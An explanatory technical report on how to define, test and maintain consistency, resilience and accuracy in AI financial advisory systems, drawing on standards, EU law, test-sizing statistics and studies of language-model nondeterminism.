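# Specifying, testing and maintaining consistency, resilience and accuracy in AI advisory systems

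## What the three requirements mean and why they are separate

An AI advisory system is a computer service that recommends what a person should do about money, health, a legal problem or a technical operation, and leaves the decision to that person. Robo-advisers, the automated platforms that propose and manage investment portfolios, are the most familiar kind. Other systems suggest which patient a nurse should see first, or which power-grid lines a control-room operator should switch. Most people who ask for advice cannot check it themselves, so the provider is responsible for showing that it is sound.

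Three requirements cover much of that burden. Consistency means that the system gives the same advice unless something that should change it has changed. Resilience means that the system maintains a stated minimum level of service during a sudden disturbance, such as the loss of a data source, and recovers afterwards. Accuracy means that the advice agrees with the facts, forecasts and standards of suitability that hold on the day the client receives it. Each requirement has a tolerance, which is the largest change or loss of performance that still meets it.

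A system can meet any two of these requirements and fail the third, so a provider has to state and test each one separately. Very high accuracy is an exception, but a narrower one than it looks.

### The parts of an advisory system

Suppose a client has a bonus of €10,000 and asks whether to pay it into her pension or use it to reduce her mortgage. The interface collects her question, age, income and attitude to risk. A retrieval component searches documents such as tax guidance and the firm's product sheets, and adds the relevant extracts to a language model's input. Data feeds supply figures that change by the day or the minute, here interest rates and fund prices. The language model writes the recommendation. Fixed rules in ordinary program code then check it. They may cap the pension contribution at the legal limit, block a product that is too risky for her, or send the case to a human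 adviser.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every candidate token, and the software draws the next one with probability proportional to exp(z/T). T is the sampling temperature, a setting the provider chooses. If the only candidates are "pension" and "mortgage" and their scores differ by 1, the software picks the higher-scoring word 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. When T is near zero, it picks that word almost every time. One such word can determine the rest of the answer, so the same client with the same question may get opposite advice on two runs.

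Older robo-advisers had no language model. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes their usual design as a questionnaire on goals, time horizon and risk tolerance, followed by a portfolio built with a standard optimisation method, and then monitoring and rebalancing. For newer systems, the paper distinguishes generative AI, which handles the conversation, from analytical AI, which calculates the allocation. This division matters for testing because deterministic optimisation code returns the same allocation for the same inputs, but an allocation that a language model writes as text may change from run to run.

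The consistency, resilience and accuracy requirements have to apply to the whole service because a single component can affect all three. The retrieval component, for example, can fetch different extracts for two wordings of one question (consistency), go down (resilience), or hold guidance that the tax authority has since withdrawn (accuracy). Assigning consistency to the temperature setting, resilience to the data feeds and accuracy to the documents would overlook this. Testing only the model leaves out most of the service.

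### Feng, Li and Liu's proposal

Feng and colleagues, who work at economics and business schools in China and Canada, propose five principles for financial planning with AI. Four are fiduciary duty (acting in the client's interest), personalisation that keeps up with the client's life, fairness, and auditability. The other, which they call technical robustness and resilience, consists of the three requirements. They argue that clients need advice most when markets are in turmoil, when a human adviser can stop and think but a program goes on executing. If the inputs differ from the model's training data, or a server goes down, they warn that the recommendations "may fail silently or misfire catastrophically".

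In their account, consistency means that a system does not give contradictory advice to clients with similar profiles or change its advice unpredictably between sessions. They recommend standardised decision rules, which treat similar clients alike, and memory mechanisms, which only help an individual client get the same answer again. Resilience is the capacity to keep functioning through shocks such as hostile inputs, sudden market dislocations and partial data outages. For this they recommend stress testing, redundant infrastructure and adversarial training, in which developers train the model on inputs built to mislead it. Accuracy requires predictions and optimisations to stay reliable as conditions change. They recommend maintaining it through continuous validation, error detection and rollback, which restores an earlier version of the software. Rollback can undo a bad update, but it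 does not help when conditions have changed, because the earlier version is even more out of date.

All this is a normative proposal, as its authors say. They test none of the remedies and set no thresholds. Their case studies of the trading platforms Robinhood and eToro cover conflicts of interest, opaque rankings and herding, but do not measure consistency, resilience or accuracy. In an appendix, they grade these three dimensions at five levels of maturity, from a calculator to a hypothetical superintelligence with "near-complete accuracy", but the grades are judgements that are not based on measurements.

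Feng and colleagues' claim that the three dimensions reinforce each other needs support, because the dimensions can also conflict. They themselves warn that a system that puts stability first may miss a genuine change in the market, and that one that recalibrates too often may react to noise. *MLHOps*, a survey by Khattak, Subasri and colleagues (2023) of how hospitals run machine-learning systems, also reports trade-offs between accuracy and robustness in the literature.

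### The same words for different things

Other engineers use the same terms but draw the boundaries between them differently. "Robustness" causes the most trouble. The main international vocabulary for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which the European standards bodies adopted unchanged in 2023. Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page that sets the committee's definitions side by side, quotes its definition of robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any ...". Resilience is the ability to recover quickly after an incident. Reliability is "consistent intended behaviour and results", which is close to what Feng and colleagues mean by consistency. The word "consistency" comes from an older ISO/IEC report, where it concerns contradictions among the documents or parts of a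 system.

The ISO/IEC definition covers "any circumstances", which nobody can test. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* when they drew up safety evidence for a driverless regional train. To make the definition checkable, they listed the conditions that the track-detecting camera model must withstand (sensor noise, poor light, dirt on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects, geometric distortion) and required a minimum score under each. They concede that such a list is hard to prove complete, and they add a separate search for weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

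Khattak and colleagues distinguish reliability, robustness and resilience by how much the operating conditions have changed. A reliable system performs satisfactorily under unchanged conditions, a robust one does so despite changes such as a shift in the data, and a resilient one does so despite a major disruption such as an attack. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents (programs that carry out tasks themselves), instead uses "reliability" as the overall term. It divides reliability into consistency (repeatable behaviour under identical conditions), robustness (stable performance under perturbations such as a reworded question or a tool that times out), predictability (stated confidence that matches actual success) and safety (limits on the harm when something goes wrong).

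The table applies the four schemes to five events. Some placements are inferences from the definitions, which were not written with these events in mind.

| Event | Feng and colleagues | ISO/IEC 22989 | Khattak and colleagues | Rabanser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client asks the same question twice | consistency | reliability | reliability | consistency |
| She asks it in other words | consistency | robustness | unclear | robustness |
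| A price feed times out | resilience | robustness during the fault, resilience in the recovery | resilience, if the disruption is major | robustness |
| An attacker crafts a misleading input | resilience | robustness | resilience | left out |
| A tax rule changes for good | accuracy | robustness | robustness | no dimension of its own |

A vendor that has tested reworded questions and a vendor that has tested a new tax code can both truthfully call their systems robust, so a buyer learns little from the word alone. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) find that both the definition and the methods of assessment are underspecified. They argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, because it depends on which aspect of performance one has in mind. A draft ISO/IEC standard on neural networks adds another term, "stability",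 for output that stays the same under specified changes of input. This is closer to consistency than anything in the 2022 vocabulary's definition of robustness. The safe course for a provider is to name both the property and the event, such as a reworded question or a new tax code.

### Where resilience ends and accuracy begins

The table lists a feed timeout and a tax rule change under different headings in Feng and colleagues' scheme, though both come from outside the system and both spoil its advice. The system can go back to working as it did before once the feed returns, but if a legislature abolishes a tax relief, working as before would produce wrong advice. For any disturbance, one can ask whether it changed what the right advice is or only prevented the system from finding it.

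Most definitions of resilience keep to this distinction. Fraunhofer's *Cyber Resilience* quotes the American standards institute NIST, which defines a resilient information system as one that keeps its essential functions running under stress, if necessary in a degraded state, and then recovers in a time that suits its purpose. ISO's draft vocabulary *Security and resilience* (2025) similarly describes an acute shock as a sudden event whose impacts may be immediate but short-term. But *Resilience (glossary)*, an entry in the systems-engineering reference work SEBoK, quotes a definition from the US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (2010) that blurs the distinction by also counting adaptation to changing conditions as resilience.

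A market crash can affect both resilience and accuracy. On the day, prices arrive late, client traffic surges and some data sources fail, so Feng and colleagues class sudden market dislocations under resilience. But the same crash may begin a long period in which share prices swing more widely and assets that used to offset one another fall together. A portfolio model that extrapolates from earlier years will then mislead clients until someone re-estimates it, even if the servers run well. Nobody knows on the day whether such a period has begun. Feng and colleagues suggest models that separate temporary noise from persistent shifts, and circuit breakers that slow down re-optimisation during turbulence. These allow more time to assess the change, but delay the response if it is real.

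The line between resilience and accuracy therefore has to be based on time. A provider can fix a recovery period in advance, say five trading days. During that period, the resilience requirement sets the minimum service. For instance, the system marks stale prices as stale and makes no automatic changes to portfolios. After the period ends, anything that has not returned to its former state becomes a matter of accuracy, and the provider has to revise the model or the rules. Five days is arbitrary. Too short a period leads to needless trading, and too long a period leads to outdated advice. Bad advice is still bad during the period, since the provider has only said how much loss of accuracy it will tolerate and for how long.

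Consistency also matters in a crash. For the client with the bonus, who may be thirty years from retirement, a bad week on the stock market is perhaps no reason to change anything. If her circumstances and the relevant long-run forecasts haven't changed, the advice should stay the same. Feng and colleagues make the related point that systems that learn from clients' behaviour may cut a client's shareholding after a temporary loss and so lock the loss in.

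### Four ways to come apart

Suppose a programmer codes the risk questionnaire backwards, so that the system treats clients who describe themselves as very cautious as very adventurous and recommends them a portfolio made up almost entirely of shares. It makes the same recommendation every time, however the question is worded, and even with half the servers down. The system would pass a test that repeats questions and compares the answers, because its answers are consistent even though they are wrong.

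A system might recommend 40% in shares on half its runs and 80% on the other half to a client for whom 60% is suitable. Its average recommendation is exactly right, but each recommendation is wrong by 20 percentage points, and a client who asks twice may be told to double her shareholding. An audit that scores each answer separately would detect this problem. It would miss a milder case, in which the system answers a yes-or-no question correctly on four runs out of five for every client. That system meets an 80% accuracy target, but two of its runs contradict each other 32% of the time.

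A third system gives accurate and consistent advice on pensions and mortgages as long as its interest-rate feed works. When the feed stops, the software keeps using the last rate it stored. Within a month, rates have risen by one percentage point, which reverses the right choice between pension and mortgage for some clients, and nobody has been warned. Engineers call this a silent failure because the system still answers normally but gives worse advice. Tests run with the feed connected could not have detected it.

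A provider may spend heavily on two data centres and a spare for every feed, and go a whole year without an outage, while its document store still holds the pension guidance from before the last budget. Every client gets the same obsolete figure, even though there has been no failure to recover from. To the client this looks just like the stopped feed, but an engineer can reconnect a feed, whereas correcting the guidance requires someone who knows the new rule.

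The simplest level in the appendix to Feng and colleagues' paper, the online mortgage or savings calculator, is a further example. It scores well on consistency and on accuracy within its narrow scope, but it lacks resilience because it fails on anything outside its programmed inputs. This shows that the three dimensions do not reinforce one another as a rule.

### How far accuracy buys consistency

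There is nonetheless a real connection between accuracy and consistency, and it is possible to say how strong it is. Assume that every case, meaning one client's question in her circumstances, has exactly one right answer. Let p be the probability that a single run gives that answer. It is high for easy cases and low for hard ones, and its average over all cases is the mean accuracy, a. Assume also that runs are independent given the case, so that the first answer has no influence on the second. Then two runs on one case are both right with probability p². Over all cases, the average of p² equals a² plus the variance of p, and a variance is never negative. Two runs therefore agree on the right answer in at least a² of cases:

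- at 80% accuracy, in at least 64% of cases;
- at 95% accuracy, in at least 90%;
- at 99% accuracy, in at least 98%.

The minimum applies when all cases are equally hard. If the system is always right on 80% of cases and always wrong on the rest, two runs are both right in 80% of cases and may give the same wrong answer on the rest. High accuracy guarantees a good deal of agreement between runs, but agreement doesn't guarantee any accuracy, as the backwards questionnaire showed.

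Whether two runs are independent makes little difference. If each run has accuracy a, it is wrong in a share 1 − a of cases, so both are right in at least 2a − 1 of cases however the runs depend on each other. That is 60% at 80% accuracy and 98% at 99%. The number of runs matters more. If k runs are independent, all of them are right in at least a^k of cases. At 99% accuracy, a client who asks the same question every month for a year, while nothing relevant changes, is guaranteed only an 89% chance of getting the right answer all twelve times.

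The same reasoning limits a claim by Rabanser and colleagues that all four of their dimensions are independent of raw capability. They score the consistency of outcomes as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of success on a task, estimated from repeated runs. If the true p is used, the score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 when accuracy is 50%, but it cannot fall below 0.36 at 80% or below 0.96 at 99%. Accuracy close to 100% therefore almost determines the score. This is compatible with their finding that reliability has so far improved far less than accuracy, but it suggests that, for this one measure, the gap must close as accuracy nears 100%.

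On questions with one right answer, a model that is nearly always right will also be consistent, though not necessarily resilient. If a client asks for the legal limit on her pension contribution, a system that is right 99% of the time will seldom contradict itself, and a separate consistency test adds little. An engineer might go further and conclude that the consistency and resilience requirements are both temporary, and that a provider should put its effort into a more capable model because both qualities will follow once the model is nearly always right.

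Much advice has more than one acceptable answer. If three funds suit a client equally well, a system that picks one of them at random is 100% accurate, yet two runs name the same fund only a third of the time. With m acceptable answers, the guaranteed rate of agreement between two runs falls from a² to a²/m, because two right answers can differ. If anything from 50% to 70% in shares is suitable, a client who follows a recommendation of 70% in March and 50% in April sells a fifth of her portfolio and pays the trading costs. Making the system more capable does not remove this problem, because both recommendations were accurate. The system has to be designed to choose one acceptable answer and keep to it.

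Resilience does not follow from the bound either. The accuracy a is an average over the cases, conditions and dates tested. If every feed was working during the test, a score of 99% does not measure how the system performs when one stops. A more capable model may well detect that an interest rate is three weeks old and warn the client, which is useful, but it cannot deduce today's rate without current data. If a were defined to cover outages and every future date too, a system with near-perfect accuracy would be resilient. But to measure a under that definition, the provider would have to switch off the feeds and see what the system recommends, which is a resilience test.

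## Writing requirements that can be tested

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports has published criteria for AI products in finance that touch on all three requirements. Outputs should be "reasonably replicable" when users enter similar prompts, information should be up to date, and customers should be able to access their accounts through another channel when the AI fails. These aims are sensible, but two testers could run the same experiment on the same product and disagree about whether it met them, because the criteria do not specify, for example, how far two answers may differ and still count as reasonably replicable.

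A testable requirement specifies which results would count as a failure, and it does so before anyone runs a test. Writing one takes seven decisions: what counts as part of the system, which behaviour to protect, which disturbances to include, how much change to tolerate, what to measure, how long the claim holds, and what happens if the system breaches the requirement. The running example is a retirement-savings adviser, a service that asks a client about her age, income, savings and attitude to risk, then recommends what share of her retirement savings to hold in stocks.

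### From a quality to a claim

Tamponi and colleagues begin with two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". They build on a more detailed scheme by Freiesleben and Grote, which has four parts. The target is what must stay stable, here the recommended stock share. The modifier is what changes, such as the wording of the client's question. The domain is the range of changes the claim covers, such as any rewording that keeps all the facts. The tolerance is how far the target may move, say five percentage points. If the domain isn't stated, the provider can dismiss any rewording that moves the stock share too far as one it never meant to include, so no test can show that the claim is false.

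Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that used the same general type of neural network to detect disease in medical images and measured how far the same accuracy score fell. In the kidney-cancer study, the researchers attacked the network with six kinds of manipulated images. In the tuberculosis study, they trained it on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. A good result on either kind of change is no evidence of how a network will handle the other.

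Reliability engineers have reached much the same conclusion. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a reliability claim is valid only if it has a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and conditions it covers) and documented evidence. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) derives 43 audit requirements from 74 earlier studies. Its requirement on scope adds the system boundary, the assumptions and a justification for whatever the audit leaves out.

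### Boundary, behaviour and disturbances

The requirements apply to the whole service, so the retirement adviser's boundary has to include its document store, data feeds, rules and interface as well as the language model. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A technician then follows the procedure, although no single component has obviously failed.

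Testable requirements are harder to write for components that belong to someone else. The adviser's language model probably comes from another company, which may change it without notice and won't let the provider inspect it. Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement for outside components after two practitioners raised the issue in their survey. Auditors must identify these components, assess how a failure or change in each would affect the system, and state how limited access weakens the conclusion. If the supplier doesn't let the provider keep using the same model version, the provider can only make claims about the service as it was on the days it was tested.

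The description of the protected behaviour should allow a stranger to mark any output as a pass or a failure. It should also reflect which errors are worse. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a filter that selects videos for children, which should reject harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, with a shoplifting detector, which may raise false alarms if it catches most thieves. Pan and colleagues reasonably count it as a success when a system that lacks grounds for an answer abstains or refers the case to a human. But an adviser that refused every client would then have a perfect record, so the requirement should also set a minimum share of clients who receive a recommendation.

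For each disturbance, the provider has to decide whether it changes the right advice. The robustness guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives the example of a system that detects false reports. The tester replaces 5% of the words in each report at random to see whether small variations change the classification. Stating the percentage makes the test repeatable. But the same method applied to the retirement adviser could turn "thirty years" from retirement into "three years", which should change the recommendation. To require stable advice, the tester has to keep the facts fixed and vary only the wording.

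Exclusions belong on the same list. Some of the practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues wanted audits to state what was out of scope. Each exclusion needs a reason, because a provider will be tempted to exclude whatever its system does badly. The system also has to enforce each exclusion. If the adviser does not cover people with problem debt, the interface has to ask about debt and send those clients elsewhere, or they will receive untested advice.

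### Tolerance, measure, period and response

The tolerance should depend on how much the client could lose. For a client with €100,000, a difference of five percentage points in stock share is €5,000. If stocks fell by 30% and her other holdings kept their value, she would lose €1,500 more with the higher stock share, or 1.5% of her savings. A provider might accept that but reject a 20-point difference, which would increase the extra loss to €6,000.

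The five-point tolerance looks attainable for existing systems, at least on average. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) sent seven language models the profiles of 200 real American households twice, with identical prompts. The recommended stock share moved by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. But an average of one point could mean that every client's figure moved by one point, which hardly matters, or that one client in ten received a figure ten points different and the others saw no change. A requirement is therefore better based on the share of clients whose figure moves by more than the tolerance.

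Tamponi and colleagues recommend first measuring performance under normal conditions, then setting the permitted deviation from that baseline. This alone is not enough for an adviser, because a system that gives suitable advice to 60% of clients in all conditions would show no deviation. The requirement also has to include an absolute minimum level of performance.

Failure counts also need a denominator. Pan and colleagues analysed tests of self-driving cars on Californian roads from December 2017 to November 2019, and defined a failure as an exit from autonomous mode. Waymo's cars had 224 failures and Zoox's had 58, but Waymo's cars had driven much further. Per thousand miles, Zoox's failure rate was about seven times as high as Waymo's. An advisory service should likewise count failures per request or per client. Even a low rate can affect many people, since a 1% failure rate on 100,000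 requests a month produces 1,000 bad answers.

A failure rate counts a recommendation one point outside the suitable range the same as one 60 points outside. Pan and colleagues therefore approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose one adviser misses the range for 1% of clients, by ten points on average, and another misses it for 0.2%, by 60 points. The first has a risk of 0.10 points per client and the second 0.12, so the second is slightly worse although it fails a fifth as often. Where a few failures are catastrophic, a sample may contain none of them, and the average will then understate the risk. A limit on the size of any single error is also useful.

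A claim about an advisory system needs an end date, because nobody can test today whether the claim will hold under next year's tax rules. It should lapse earlier if the provider changes the model, the documents or the rules, because the evidence would then come from a different service. One practitioner in the survey cautioned against repeating the assessment after every minor change. The provider can avoid this by listing in advance which changes require a new assessment.

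The last decision is how to handle a breach. Owotogbe and colleagues want an organisation to settle who investigates, who decides on the correction, who may approve continued use and who must be told. In advisory work, repairing the software does not help clients who have already acted on bad advice. To find them, the provider must have stored each recommendation with the model version and data used to produce it.

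### How practitioners responded

Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate the requirements, and 128 gave usable answers. About 81% of all ratings were positive, and the figure for the requirement on scope was the same. Agreement with individual requirements ranged only from 72% to 88%, so the ratings give little help in choosing between them. The support is also limited because four-fifths of the respondents had at most three years' experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and the researchers have not yet tested whether following the list improves audits.

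The written comments are more informative. One respondent feared "over-burdening low risk systems", and several wanted shared measures but no compulsory tools. Another complained that the list confused auditing with engineering, since having a safeguard doesn't prove that it works. This last objection also applies to how requirements are worded. A requirement would state what the client receives when the main price feed stops, whereas "The adviser has a backup price feed" only describes a design. A provider could have the backup installed and still fail the requirement.

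### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Paragraph 1 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. The article sets no thresholds, and the European Commission's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* explains that "accuracy" in the Act means a set of quality measures chosen to fit the task, including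 but not limited to the percentage of correct answers.

In paragraph 1, "consistently" refers to levels of performance over time, which is narrower than what consistency means for an advisory system. An adviser with steady accuracy would arguably meet the requirement even if it gave the same client contradictory answers. A provider that wants to protect clients from such contradictions has to write its own requirement.

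Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies were due to deliver theirs by April 2025. Late that year, Tamponi and colleagues reported that completion had been delayed to early 2026, and they doubted that general standards could be specific enough for particular uses. The planned standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still under development according to AESIA's guide of December 2025. Following that standard creates no presumption of compliance until the standards bodies adopt a final version and the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

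An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 also delayed the duties themselves, the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, according to an annotated copy of *Article 15*. Providers that breach their duties after those dates risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note.

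Annex III does not list investment advice. The financial uses it lists are assessing people's creditworthiness, which the National Law Review also gives as an example, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The retirement adviser is therefore not currently high-risk, but it could become so if the provider extended it to decide who qualifies for a mortgage. In other fields, Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems and safety components in the supply of electricity. The electricity category may cover some tools for grid operators.

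For the retirement adviser, older financial rules matter more. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a firm that gives investment advice to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, her financial situation and her objectives, including her tolerance for risk and her ability to bear losses. The firm may then recommend only what suits her. A delegated regulation of 2017 adds that the firm remains fully responsible when an automated system makes the assessment and must take reasonable steps to ensure the client's information is reliable. MiFID II defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments, which covers a service that proposes particular funds but may not cover one that gives only a percentage.

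These rules set the standard for the accuracy requirement, but they do not permit any error rate, because every client is entitled to suitable advice. If a provider sets an error threshold of 5%, the threshold applies only to whether the system passes a test and does not allow the firm to give unsuitable advice to 5% of its clients.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025, whether or not they use AI. It requires them to maintain continuity and recovery plans, set their own recovery time for each function, and manage the risks from outside suppliers of computing services. All but the smallest firms must test the systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. DORA mainly covers the availability, integrity and security of systems and data, so an AI advisory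 system still needs a separate accuracy requirement.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the provider claims that the adviser fails for fewer than 1% of clients, and a test on n clients produces no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p compatible with the result at the 95% level, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 tests without a failure support a claim of "below 1%", and 3,000 support "below 0.1%".

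The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two, so the claim of "below 1%" then needs about 475 or 630 tests. The provider must choose the test plan before testing starts. Suppose it plans 300 tests, sees one failure and continues to 475 because the formula would then allow the claim. A system with a true failure rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from about 5% to about 7.5%.

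Repeated runs on the same client may not be independent. A tester who runs 30 clients ten times each has 300 results, but if a fault depends on the client's circumstances and appears on all ten runs, the test contains only 30 independent cases. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10%. The clients must also be a random sample from the operating envelope. Even then, the bound does not cover attacks, because an attacker searches for inputs on which the system fails.

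A rule that allows no failures also often rejects good systems. An adviser with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. The provider could instead run 2,000 tests and allow up to 12 failures. This supports the same claim of "below 1%", and the same adviser would pass about 79% of the time. It requires nearly seven times as many tests, which is trivial when software checks the answers but expensive when people do.

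### A requirement sheet for the retirement-savings adviser

All the numbers on this sheet are illustrative. They show the form of a requirement and are not recommended thresholds.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| System boundary | interface, document store and retrieval, price and interest-rate feeds, language model (fixed version), rule checks, referral to a human adviser |
| Protected behaviour | the recommended share of retirement savings in stocks, from 0% to 100% |
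| Operating envelope | residents of one EU country aged 25 to 60, with €5,000 to €500,000 in retirement savings |
| Exclusions | clients with problem debt or less than five years from retirement, whom the interface refers to a human adviser |
| Minimum coverage | at least 90% of clients inside the envelope receive a recommendation in normal operation |
| Limit on a single error | any stock share more than 30 points outside the suitable range leads to an investigation |
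| Period | three months, or until a change to the model, documents, rules or tax law |

| Requirement | Disturbance | Numerical line | Test | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | none: the same record and question, entered twice on one day | the two stock shares differ by more than 5 points for fewer than 5% of clients | 400 clients, two runs each, at most 12 failures | a human adviser reviews new recommendations until the provider has fixed the cause |
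| Resilience | loss of any one data source | fewer than 1% of requests get an unmarked answer based on missing or outdated data, or no answer within 30 seconds; full service returns within 4 hours | 300 separate simulated faults for each source, one request per fault, no failures; two full recovery drills | the service stops giving recommendations that depend on the source |
| Accuracy | changes in prices, products and rules up to the day of the advice | the stock share is outside the range that two qualified advisers agree is suitable for fewer than 5% of clients | 400 recent cases, at most 12 failures | the provider suspends advice for the affected group and contacts clients who have already received it |

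The consistency requirement covers only exact repetition. Other disturbances, such as a reworded question or a client who rates her attitude to risk differently six months later, each need their own requirement.

Resilience tests are counted by fault, because a tester who sends 300 requests during one outage learns little about the next. The sheet therefore requires 300 separate faults for each of the five data sources, or 1,500 automated tests in total. There is much less evidence for the four-hour recovery time. After two successful drills, the 95% upper bound on the rate of failed recoveries is still 78%, so the provider has to rely mainly on its knowledge of how the recovery procedure works.

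The accuracy test takes the most work because people have to judge the cases. If each of the two advisers spends ten minutes on a case, 400 cases take about 133 hours every three months. The provider could cut this to 100 cases with at most one failure and still support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%. But a system that fails for 2% of clients would pass only 40% of the time, compared with about 94% under the larger test.

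## Does the same question get the same answer?

In the consistency test for the retirement-savings adviser, a tester enters the same record and question twice on one day. An ordinary computer program would pass every time. A service built on a language model may fail for reasons unrelated to the client, some of which remain after the provider has switched off the model's deliberate randomness. Clients also rarely use the same words twice, and different wording can change the answer even when the facts stay the same.

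### Why the answer varies

Sampling is the most familiar reason the same question gets different answers. The software picks each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Lowering the temperature makes it pick the top-scoring token more often, but not every time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service model that chooses between four next steps. Even at a temperature of 0.5, it chooses a step other than the top-scoring one in about one run in eight.

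The longer an answer is, the more likely it is that the software picks a lower-scoring token at least once. If it picks the top-scoring token 99% of the time, only about 13% of 200-token answers will consist entirely of top-scoring tokens.

A service that uses sampling could still be repeatable. The "random" numbers come from a fixed algorithm that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed with the same scores always gives the same text. But the scores can change between runs, which can change the text.

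Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model computes its scores from many long sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Its low-level routines, called kernels, split up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, so a client's scores depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at the time.

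Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation among engineers that this variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, because the kernels involved return identical results when the whole batch is identical. The result seems random only to the individual user, who cannot see the rest of the batch.

At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so a tiny change in the scores matters only when two tokens nearly tie. The company asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. Both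 birthplaces are correct, but in an advisory answer a near tie could be between words that change the advice, such as "pension" and "mortgage".

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined the token probabilities of four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Batching shifted the probabilities by similar amounts in all four models. The shifts were noticeable for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for those close to 0 or 1, so a model should vary less if its answers are short or most of its token choices are clear-cut. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) also affect the output. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change all the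 steps that follow. Answers are most likely to vary in finely balanced cases that need long reasoning, which are the sort of cases people seek advice about.

Retrieval can also make answers vary. The search software may return two equally relevant extracts in either order, and an update to the index may replace one of them. Either change gives the model a different input, which fixing the seed will not correct.

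Rewording also changes the input, and it can change which documents the search finds. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, tested two small models at temperature zero and counted distinct outputs as a share of all runs. Substituting synonyms in the prompts raised that share from 0.24 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.09 to 0.27 for the other. This is weak evidence about advice, because the study is small and counts every change in an output's wording as a difference.

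### What counts as the same answer

The strictest measure is an exact match, in which every character is the same. It is easy to automate and is the right test for whether the computation repeats exactly. It is too strict for advice, since "60% in stocks" and "a stock share of 60%" do not match. Allowing a few characters to differ is worse, because opposite advice could then count as a match. "You should not transfer your pension" and "You should now transfer your pension" differ by one character in 36.

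A factual comparison checks only the parts of each answer that matter. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) records a difference if two answers cite different sources or if any figure differs by more than 5%, a tolerance taken from accounting practice. The printed formula, however, compares the raw difference between the figures with 0.05, so it would flag €1,000 against €1,001. A provider that uses the formula should first divide the difference by one of the figures. For a stock share, which is already a percentage, a tolerance in percentage points is simpler.

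Other measures are based on whether each run succeeded. If each run on a case is right with probability p, and runs are independent, at least one of k runs is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and all k are right with probability p^k. The first probability is useful to a programmer who can try five candidate programs and keep the one that works. An adviser should report the second probability, because a client who cannot tell which of five answers is right does not benefit from only one of them being right.

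Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the system's probability of success on a task. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose a steady adviser is always right on the same 80 of 100 cases and always wrong on the other 20, while an erratic adviser is right with probability 0.8 on every case. Both have an expected accuracy of 80%, but the steady adviser's outcome consistency is 1 and the erratic adviser's is 0.36.

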